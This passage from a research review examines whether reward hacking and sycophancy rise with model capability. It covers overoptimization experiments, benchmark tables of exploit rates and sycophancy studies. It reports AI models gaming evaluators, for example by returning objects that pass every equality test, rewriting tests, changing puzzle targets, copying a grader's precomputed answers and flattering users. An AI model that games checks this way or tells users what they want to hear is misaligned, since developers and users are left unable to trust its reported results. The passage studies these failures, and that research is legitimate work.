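Most of these arguments hold the policy's abilities fixed and increase the optimization pressure. They apply to capability only with a further premise, usually that a more capable model optimizes harder against the same evaluator. Wang and colleagues use their account to explain why reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter. They attribute this to the compression of human goals into a simple score, the search pressure of training, and the adaptation of models and evaluators to each other. But a developer could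 strengthen all three without using a more capable model, by choosing a cruder evaluator, training for longer, and running more rounds of training against that evaluator.

In reinforcement learning, a more capable model could plausibly apply more optimization pressure, because it might explore more strategies or learn more from each reward. In best-of-n sampling it would not, because the pressure depends only on n. Gao and colleagues had thought a larger policy might overoptimize sooner, but the larger of the two they tested did not.

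In what Gao and colleagues call adversarial Goodhart, a policy actively manipulates the proxy. It can do this only if it is capable enough to work out what the evaluator will accept, so greater capability could widen the gap. But the gap need not widen, because the evaluator may also be a model, and a more capable evaluator may be harder to manipulate.

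## Overoptimization curves for small and large models

Gao and colleagues studied how far a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. They varied the size of the reward model, the number of comparisons it was trained on and the size of the policy, so their experiments directly test whether the gap between rated and actual helpfulness is wider for a larger policy.

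### A reward model in place of people

The gold model, which stood in for human raters, was a 6-billion-parameter reward model that Ouyang and colleagues had trained on their contractors' rankings. The policy was a GPT-3 model trained on example answers written by people. It wrote pairs of answers to the same request, and the gold model labeled the one it scored higher as better. Unlike a contractor, the gold model was perfectly consistent. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons, kept a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized policies against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning. The gold model scored the resulting answers but did not influence the optimization.

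One request was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked these answers as the number of candidates grew.

| Candidates (n) | Answer picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
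| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy scored the right answer highest among ten candidates, but among a hundred it scored a tornado highest, and the gold score dropped while the proxy score rose. The last row shows a weakness of the method, because the gold model scores a pothole above a sponge and the experiment treats that ranking as correct. Results for single questions like this one are erratic, and regular curves appear only in averages over many requests.

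### The two curves

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the KL divergence between each optimized policy and its starting point. KL divergence is the average, over the answers the optimized policy writes, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become since the start. It is zero for a policy that hasn't changed. If a policy used to give a certain answer once in 55 attempts and now always gives it, the KL divergence is log 55, or about 4 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

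With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting policy's gold reward set to zero, two formulas matched the results:

- Best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β log d)

α determines how fast gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends down. Both values depend on the method and the reward model.

If α = 1 and β = 0.25, gold reward under the best-of-n formula peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches at about n = 147. Suppose also that the proxy score rises by 1 for each unit of d. In the experiments, the proxy score rose roughly linearly with d, but a straight line did not predict it well.

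| n | KL divergence (nats) | d | Proxy score | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.48 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 2.50 |

The gap opens as soon as selection starts, while the answers are still improving. In this example it equals β times the KL divergence, so it keeps growing at the same rate past the peak, where the answers get worse but their scores keep rising. At d = 4, which would take about 24 million candidates, the selected answers are no better than the policy's first attempts.

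The reinforcement-learning formula with the same two numbers peaks at d = e³, about 20, or roughly 400 nats. The fitted values differ between the methods, so this only illustrates how much later a logarithm bends the curve. That is consistent with the finding that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning had the larger gap between proxy and gold early on and then reached a higher gold peak.

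Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes on the data, not by deriving them. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite.

### Two policy sizes

If capability itself widened the gap, a larger policy should reach its peak at a smaller KL divergence or show a larger gap at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues optimized policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy, and repeated the comparison with a 3-billion-parameter proxy.

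Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same too. The larger policy began with better answers and gained less from optimization, most clearly with best-of-n sampling. So policy size had no visible effect on the gap in this experiment, though the larger policy's overrated answers were better. Gao and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that this kind of training can be treated as reweighting what the policy already does. A larger policy would then start from a better imitation of the human-written examples without optimizing any harder against the reward model.

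This result is weak evidence. It rests on two policy sizes only a factor of five apart, and Gao and colleagues say that a more careful study might find trends they missed. The policies were GPT-3 models from 2022, which had not gone through the long reinforcement learning that later models receive. The most serious limit is that the gold model stands in for human judgment. A policy that learned to mislead the gold model would appear to have improved, so the experiment cannot test whether larger policies are better at fooling people.

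### Policy size in later experiments

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found less overoptimization in larger models. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy to favour the preferred answer in each pair, without a separate reward model. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization (DPO), the best-known of these algorithms, and two relatives, IPO and SLiC. They ran each method at seven settings for how tightly training kept the policy near its starting point. GPT-4 judged whether a model's summary was better than the one in the dataset.

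Under the same settings, the smallest model moved much further from its starting point and began to lose quality almost immediately. The largest was less prone to this, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. The smaller models also relied more on length, in that an answer's length alone better explained the change in its probability.

In these methods the policy also acts as the reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger evaluator, and the improvement with size could come from either role. The methods have no separate proxy score, so the experiment shows when quality falls but doesn't measure the gap between rated and actual helpfulness. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted GPT-4's verdicts well, but a parabola in d, the shape used for best-of-n sampling, fitted them about as well.

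*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of sizes. In training, a policy answered medical questions and GPT-4o-mini decided which items on a checklist each answer met. Three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the same items but took no part in training. At regular points, the team measured what share of the items for which the policy had just begun to earn credit were rejected by all three checkers. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, this share rose from 39% to 65% over training. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

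The trend is flat across sizes, with one evaluator and one task. This is better evidence than the GPT-3 comparison because the evaluator is a language model of the kind developers use, and stronger outside models do the checking. But the team ran each configuration only once, and the share covers only new credits, so the total gap could still differ between sizes.

For short stories, the effect of policy size depended on the kind of evaluator. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters against a 4-billion-parameter judge. The judge read two stories and picked the better one, either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. A fixed 32-billion-parameter gold judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the policies on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means winning ten comparisons for every one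 lost.

Against the judge that answered immediately, larger policies reached higher gold ratings. The 8-billion policy averaged 1,645 over its best five checkpoints and the 4-billion policy 1,467, which means the larger policy would win about 74% of comparisons between them. Against the reasoning judge, the 8-billion policy still had the highest peak, but it reached that peak at about step 130 of 460 and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest policies peaked near the end. Raychev and colleagues say that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but that their data do not establish this.

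The early peak is the only sign in these experiments that a larger policy overoptimizes faster. A developer who trains every model for the same number of steps would be more likely to overshoot with the large one. The larger GPT-3 policy, however, moved less per step and peaked at the same KL divergence as the smaller one, so it would have peaked after more steps. A difference in size between policy and evaluator is an unlikely explanation, since Gao and colleagues saw similar results with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

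There are also reasons to doubt the story-writing result. Each curve comes from a single run, and the records of KL divergence are too incomplete to compare policies at equal distances from their starting points. The gold judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of human-written pairs, but this is weak evidence that it can judge stories from an optimized policy. With the immediate judge and a 4-billion-parameter policy, 94% of the stories at the highest-rated checkpoint began with the same line, yet the gold judge still rated that checkpoint highly.

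### Larger reward models and more comparisons

The size of the reward model had a much clearer effect than the size of the policy. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models could be optimized further before gold reward fell. In reinforcement learning, α was about the same for every proxy and β shrank steadily as the proxy grew, so the curves started alike but bent later for larger proxies. In the earlier best-of-n example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from n = 147 to about n = 1,400 and raises gold reward at the peak from 1 to 1.25.

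*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a summarization task. Proxies with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters performed about equally well at first, but the smaller one lost accuracy much faster as the policy trained against it.

More comparisons also helped, but below about 2,000, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than guessing. Above that threshold, larger proxies generally improved faster with more data. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. Guessing gives a prediction error (log loss) of 0.693. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, going over the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684, and training once on 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

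Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the developer allows, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

In a simplified problem, the quality of every possible answer is drawn at random from a normal distribution, and the best of m answers is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about any others, so however hard a policy optimizes, it can at best choose the best of those 2M. Limiting the KL divergence to K similarly caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations, and the lower of the two caps applies.

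Returns to data therefore diminish steeply. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41%. The formula also implies that K should grow in proportion to log M, because a smaller K leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, which they trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the peak gold reward over best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation in those peaks. A version growing with log M explained 99.0%, one growing with √M explained 80.3%, and one growing with M explained 57.1%. The results therefore show a slow rise but don't determine its exact shape. For the two larger proxies,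 the square-root form did better than log M. The slow rise remained when random noise flipped about a third of the labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

The revised law doesn't settle how policy size matters, because the same 4-billion-parameter policy generated every answer. In the theory, a policy's ability would matter through the spread in quality among its answers, since the ceiling is proportional to that spread. As in the variance formula, more varied answers allow larger gains from selection. The theory also doesn't predict the fall past the peak. Its proxy is the best estimate that the comparisons allow, so there is no gap between the proxy's average score for the chosen answers and their average true quality. Reward models in practice are not that well calibrated.

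Developers can also improve the evaluator with fresh comparisons. If they split a run into k rounds and retrain the reward model on new comparisons before each one, the reinforcement-learning formula predicts that the final gold reward will rise by βd log k. With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 10, the predicted reward is 4.2 for one round and 7.7 for four. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, and it must, because the predicted gain grows without limit.

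### More accurate evaluators in training

An evaluator that scores better on a fixed test may still be worse to train against. In the story-writing experiments, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than immediate judges did at every size. Yet immediate judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched pairs of runs. In a separate comparison, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate partway through its own training produced better policies than the finished version, which was 82.3% accurate. Raychev and colleagues caution that the gold judge also answers immediately, so it may share the immediate judges' preferences. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of run, it chose the immediate judge's policy in 42, too close to an even split to settle which policies were better.

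Judge size was a more reliable guide. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, replacing a 4-billion-parameter immediate judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the gold peak from 1,488 to 1,719. The gold peak kept rising after the judge became larger than the policy.

Replacing the evaluator also made a large difference in the medical experiments. Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against GPT-OSS-120B, an open model. It agreed with the three checkers on 92% of items, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. The share of new credits that all three checkers rejected stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend.

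The stronger evaluator applied the checklists well, but the checklists were incomplete. About 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, and very little to errors or padding. The three checkers preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of requests when they compared answers item by item using the checklists, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared them without the checklists. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

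## Experiments that separate capability from amount of training

Gao and colleagues compared two policies that differed in size by a factor of five. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. They separately varied the length of training, how precisely a policy could act, and how well it could observe its surroundings. Their policies were small neural networks that controlled simulations, and they did not test language models.

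### Size, training, precision and observation in simulations

The simulations covered road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed proxies for them, each paired with a true reward. Some proxies weighted the right goals incorrectly. Others replaced a goal with a measure that resembled it. One measured traffic speed only near a junction. The researchers trained the policies on the proxy alone and tracked the true reward.

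In one traffic task, a self-driving car has to join a highway among cars that drive like humans. The true reward favours short journeys, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car before it joined. This raised the average speed, because far more cars were on the highway than waiting to join it, but the average journey got longer because the stopped car made no progress.

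As the networks grew, true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five (three in traffic and one in the COVID simulation), it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so measurements on smaller networks would have given little warning. True reward did not fall for the other four proxies. For example, in one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded survival and penalised shooting, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they scored more points.

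Pan and colleagues tested each of the other three factors in a single simulation.

| Change | Simulation | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose at first, then fell |
| Finer control of acceleration | Traffic | Roughly level | Fell |
| More testing for infections | COVID-19 | Roughly level | Fell slightly |

Finer control is the closest of these to a change in capability alone, because the network's size stayed fixed. It didn't raise the policy's proxy reward, and it lowered the true reward. The Riverraid test suggests that longer training and larger networks don't always have the same effect. Longer training lowered true reward under a proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying, but larger networks didn't under what appears to be the same proxy.

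Pan and colleagues ran these extra tests because, they caution, a larger model is not always a more capable agent. Their results also depend on what they chose as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, the proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, the larger networks' treatment cost more overall. A patient who could easily afford the insulin might not see this as a failure.

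These networks learned all their skill from the flawed reward, so a larger network's extra ability came from optimizing that reward. A language model learns most of its abilities from text before reinforcement learning starts, so it is easier to vary its capability separately from the amount of training against a flawed reward. Researchers did this with small language models in 2026.

### How capable a model has to be to cheat

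In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) gave models of different sizes the same amount of training on a flawed reward. They trained Qwen coding models on programming-contest problems and rewarded them for the share of tests passed in an incomplete test harness (the software that runs the tests). The harness had three known holes. One let a program pass every comparison with the right answer by returning an object that Python treats as equal to everything. The researchers used a complete harness, which did not affect the reward, to check whether the programs worked. They counted an answer as a hack if it passed at least 80% of the flawed tests but scored below 10% on the complete ones.

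By the end of training, the hack rate was 8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48% for the one with 7 billion and 65% for the one with 14 billion. Beigi and colleagues also showed each model a fixed set of cheating programs and asked it whether each program solved the task, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. The smallest model clearly answered all three questions for 10% of the programs, compared with 62% and 78% for the larger models, so it may have cheated rarely because it did not understand how.

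The smallest model may also have needed longer training before it began to cheat. The pass rate of the 14-billion-parameter model's programs on the complete harness rose to a peak of 49% at about step 100, then dropped to 12% while their pass rate on the flawed harness climbed to 86%. Frequent cheating began only around step 164, so a shorter run would have made this model look much more honest. Beigi and colleagues describe the smallest model as having converged, which makes a late start less likely, but only a longer run could rule it out.

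The increase in score from 7 to 14 billion parameters is harder to interpret because some of it may come from earlier training instead of size. The 7-billion model's score of 62% matches the figure reported for its base version, whereas the 14-billion model had already gone through instruction tuning, which raised this score by 8 to 17 points in three model families.

*Countdown-Code* shows that a small model can cheat readily if the exploit is simple. Its task is based on an arithmetic game, and the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file for its solution and another containing the test, and it returns both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, rewriting the test or changing the target. The true reward checks the answer against the original puzzle.

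Eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters were trained directly with reinforcement learning on this task. Only two learned to cheat, and one of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was among the smallest. It cheated on about 60% of puzzles by changing the target to a number it could reach. Most of the larger models got better at the puzzles instead.

The two studies suggest that the minimum capability a model needs to cheat depends on the exploit. Changing a number in a file takes little skill, but defeating a test harness takes some knowledge of how it works. Among models capable enough to cheat, size is also a poor guide to how often they do. Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated in *Countdown-Code*, even after fine-tuning on data that included some cheating, yet Beigi and colleagues measured a 48% hack rate in an instruction-tuned Llama of that size.

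A small model's low hack rate may also reflect its training data. Before reinforcement learning, *Countdown-Code* fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. Qwen2.5-7B went on to cheat on 96% of puzzles, but Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20%. *Countdown-Code* then trained the smaller models on 2,000 solutions with a larger share of cheating. When 5% of the solutions cheated, Llama-3.2-3B reached a hack rate of about 80%, so its earlier low rate was not due to an inability to cheat. That dataset had only 100 cheating examples, compared with nearly 190 in the first, so their share seems to have mattered more than their number.

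*Countdown-Code* also trained its small and large models differently. It updated all the parameters of the 3- and 4-billion-parameter models, but trained the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters. Differences between the small and large models could therefore come from the training method rather than their size.

The timing of the cheating fits the idea that models exploit an evaluator when honest progress becomes harder. In the two models that cheated without having seen examples of cheating, it started when true reward stopped rising. In Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, which had seen examples, it started as true reward fell. The plateau is better evidence for this explanation than the fall, because a model that switches to cheating solves fewer puzzles by definition.

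Beigi and colleagues found that changing a model's reward can stop it cheating without removing its ability to cheat. At about step 180, when the 14-billion-parameter model was cheating on about 40% of problems, they switched its reward from a flawed harness to the complete one. The cheating rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model's ability to recognise and explain the exploits hardly changed. When they brought back the flawed harness 80 steps later, frequent cheating returned after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

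Willingness to cheat also varies widely among much more capable models. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents ten programs from an agent that had learned to cheat, as examples for a new task. Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77%, but GPT-5.5 did so in only 0.4%. Most of the small open models also stayed near zero. One of them was the same model as the agent that had learned to cheat, but without that training, so its low rate doesn't necessarily mean it was too small to use the trick.

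### Thirteen models on the same tasks

Thaman's Reward Hacking Benchmark allows a comparison across commercial models. Unlike ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks no honest program can pass, it uses tasks that have honest solutions as well as shortcuts. Each model works in an isolated computer environment with a command line, Python and 15 minutes per task. The tasks fall into four families of six steps each:

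- Data pipeline: cleaning event records and training a simple model on them.
- Log forensics: tracing a fault through the logs of a computer service.
- Performance optimization: making a program faster without breaking it.
- Multi-file reconstruction: rebuilding a dataset from scattered pieces.

Thaman's software decides whether a run succeeded by recomputing the right answers outside the environment, and it checks separately for exploits in the record of commands and files. In one log-forensics task, a model must find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight commands if done honestly. A run of OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them using two commands. The answers were right, so the run counted as both a success and an exploit. Because a run like this has no gap between its rated and actual results, the exploit rate measures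 only how often a model takes routes that can produce a gap.

| Model | Success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 82.0% | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.1% | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84.0% | 3.9% | 8.2% |
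| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 82.6% | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 84.8% | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, at 86.2% and 87.9%, but their exploit rates on standard tasks were 0% and 11.8%. Capability alone therefore doesn't predict how often a model cheats. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and exploit rates is only 0.26.

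That weak correlation depends heavily on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and without them it rises to about 0.6. Within three of the four companies, the models with more exploits also tended to succeed more often, as with GPT-4o and o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and the two DeepSeek models. Anthropic is the exception, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a higher success rate and a lower exploit rate than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. So the benchmark shows that a highly capable model need not cheat often, but it doesn't rule out some effect of capability. The success rates also span only 12 points, which makes a relationship hard to measure.

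### Two DeepSeek models with the same pretraining

The closest comparison in the benchmark is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share a 671-billion-parameter architecture and the same pretraining. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. The 95% confidence intervals for their exploit rates are far apart, at 0.1% to 2.6% for V3 and 10.0% to 18.5% for R1-Zero. R1-Zero's success rate was only 3.4 points higher than V3's, while its exploit rate was 23 times as high.

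The difference probably comes from post-training, but that doesn't mean reinforcement learning taught R1-Zero to cheat. V3's training on example answers, which R1-Zero never had, may have taught it to follow the instructions in a task. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. Testing the base model without any post-training, and V3 after additional reinforcement learning, would help separate these explanations.

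The small-model experiments give some support to reinforcement learning as a cause. Beigi and colleagues saw frequent cheating emerge as a single model trained against a flawed reward. But six of the eight models in *Countdown-Code* did not learn to cheat, though they also trained against a flawed reward, so reinforcement learning is not enough by itself. The outcome also depends on whether the model discovers an exploit that earns more reward than honest work.

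The sample is large enough to compare the models overall, but the differences between task families are less reliable. Each model tried ten instances per family, along with 35 chains in which later steps depend on earlier ones. Even if every instance covered all six steps, that would give about 60 single-step attempts per family, so one exploit would produce a rate above 1%. Thaman reports rates of 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in the individual families, which seem too low for these counts to produce. Still, R1-Zero's rates of 12.1% to 15.8% leave little doubt that it exploits more often than V3.

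The automatic detector may also miss exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs it had flagged and found three mistakes, then checked 50 it had not flagged and found none. That result is still compatible with misses in as many as 6% of unflagged runs, so a reported rate of 0% is less certain than it looks. Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds.

Thaman extends the DeepSeek result to other companies by dividing models into "RL-reasoning" and "production-aligned" groups, and attributes the low exploit rates of the Claude 4.5 models to production-aligned training. But by Thaman's own definition, production-aligned training also includes reinforcement learning, and there is little outside evidence of how much each commercial model received. Thaman also places Claude 3.7 Sonnet between the two groups and treats its intermediate exploit rate as support for the grouping. The grouping would be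 more convincing if it were based on documented training and made before the results were known. As it stands, it describes which models cheated more, but can't show that one kind of training made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more honest than o3.

### Harder tasks and tighter environments

All 13 models cheated more often on harder versions of the tasks, by between 1.2 and 8.4 percentage points. These versions had two to ten times as much data, tighter time and memory limits, and more hidden checks. The typical honest solution took 23 tool calls, compared with 12 on the standard tasks, which fits the idea that models cheat more when honest solutions take more work. The increase for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0% to 1.8%, could be chance on its own, so the evidence is that the rate rose for every model.

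Harder tasks can also make the effect of post-training look larger or smaller, depending on the measure. The difference between R1-Zero's and V3's exploit rates grew from 13.3 to 18.4 percentage points, but the ratio fell from 23 to less than six. A researcher who reported only the ratio would conclude that the models had become more alike.

Exploits also became more common in longer chains, with the sharpest rise at five steps. In each family, a model can check its own results on the first four steps, and the fifth is the first that the benchmark grades against hidden data or conditions. Thaman argues that shortcuts become more attractive when a model cannot confirm that its honest work is right. But longer chains also contain more work and more opportunities to cheat, so the rise at five steps doesn't isolate the effect of hidden grading.

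Thaman then tightened the environment by randomizing intermediate outputs, verifying each step, protecting the grader's files and removing files the model did not need. Protecting the grader's files had the largest single effect, lowering the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%. All four changes together lowered it to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates in the table, so it probably covers a different mix of runs.

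The models' capability and training stayed the same while nearly nine in ten exploits disappeared, so a trend in exploit rates across generations of models could come entirely from better or worse test environments. But tightening the environment only removes opportunities for exploits. It doesn't make a model less inclined to use the ones that remain. Thaman expects the benefit to shrink as models get better at finding subtler exploits.

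## Sycophancy across model sizes and generations

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, at the expense of accuracy or good advice. It affects the gap between rated and actual helpfulness most directly when users rate the answers to their own questions. Suppose users ask 100 factual questions, hold a mistaken belief about 20 of them, and approve an answer only if it fits what they already believe. A model that knows every answer and never defers to users is right 100 times and approved 80 times, so its approval minus its accuracy is −20 points. An equally knowledgeable model that defers on those 20 questions is right 80 times and approved 100 times, a gap of +20 points. A ranking based on approval would place the less accurate model higher.

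If models became more sycophantic as they became more capable, this alone could widen the gap. Studies from 2022 and 2023 found that sycophancy rose with model size. Most of the 2026 evidence shows a fall or no clear trend, and the studies that still report a rise have problems. The studies also measure different behaviours, including repeating a user's opinions, abandoning correct facts and flattering the user, and a trend in one may not appear in the others.

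### Whether raters reward agreement

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five AI assistants and found that they wrongly admitted mistakes when users challenged them, slanted their feedback towards users' opinions and repeated users' errors. The researchers looked for a cause in human preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Optimizing answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful.

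Newer evidence suggests this preference is weaker than people often assume. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated deserved from undeserved agreement with a user's claim. They used an AI judge to grade answers in three sets of human comparisons: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which paid workers play the user; Chatbot Arena, in which visitors vote; and Community Alignment, which samples annotators in five countries. For each set, they took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more validating answer and subtracted the share in which people preferred the less validating one.

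| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All comparisons | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| User makes a valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| User makes an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured validation more when the user was right, as good raters should. The Chatbot Arena result is more worrying, because visitors there favoured validation most when the user's moral claim was wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even sensible ratings could mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, the model may learn to reward agreement itself.

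AI judges can also introduce the bias. In the same work, the team searched for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge favour sycophantic answers, and wrote scoring rubrics that emphasized or suppressed each one. They then used the rubrics to train a 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps. Rubrics that emphasized the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points compared with rubrics that suppressed them. But the team had selected these values for their likely effect, and values chosen at random moved sycophancy in both directions.

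Users also seem to want only a limited amount of agreement. In an experiment in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), participants found a chatbot less useful and less enjoyable when its instructions made it more sycophantic than usual. Sycophancy therefore raises ratings only under some conditions, and a more sycophantic model does not necessarily have a wider gap between rated and actual helpfulness.

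### Repeating the user's opinions

The claim that sycophancy grows with model size goes back to Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They gave models a short description of a user, followed by a question on politics, philosophy or research on language models, and checked whether the answer matched the view the user would probably hold. Larger models matched it more often, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, did so in over 90% of answers on philosophy and language-model research.

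Perez and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and found that models with none were about as sycophantic as models with a lot. The rise in sycophancy with model size therefore did not come from optimization against human ratings. Perez and colleagues suggested that models learn sycophancy from online text, where people often talk to others who share their views. RLHF did not remove it, and raters who like agreement could reinforce it.

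In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested Google's PaLM models, which have up to 540 billion parameters, before and after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of instructions and good responses. Sycophancy rose with size, and instruction tuning raised it further. Models that rejected a false sum when the user gave no opinion would agree with it if the user did.

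These results show that sycophancy increased with size in the models of the time, but mostly on questions without a correct answer, such as political ones, where agreeing with the user may not make an answer less accurate. Larger models are also better at inferring someone's likely beliefs from a biography, which may raise their sycophancy scores. A small model that ignores the biography may not have understood its relevance.

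Wei and colleagues also found that extra training on artificial examples, in which the truth of a claim did not depend on the user's opinion, reduced sycophancy. Since a developer can change the behaviour with a modest amount of data, later generations could be less sycophantic even if increasing a model's size still made it more so.

### Giving up right answers

Questions with known answers test more directly whether agreement reduces accuracy. In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) put about 42,600 trivia and science questions to 14 open models, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model answered every question first without a suggestion, then again after the user suggested either the right answer or a plausible wrong one. The researchers phrased the suggestions in 21 ways, from "I am not very sure" to "my friend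 who is an expert said".

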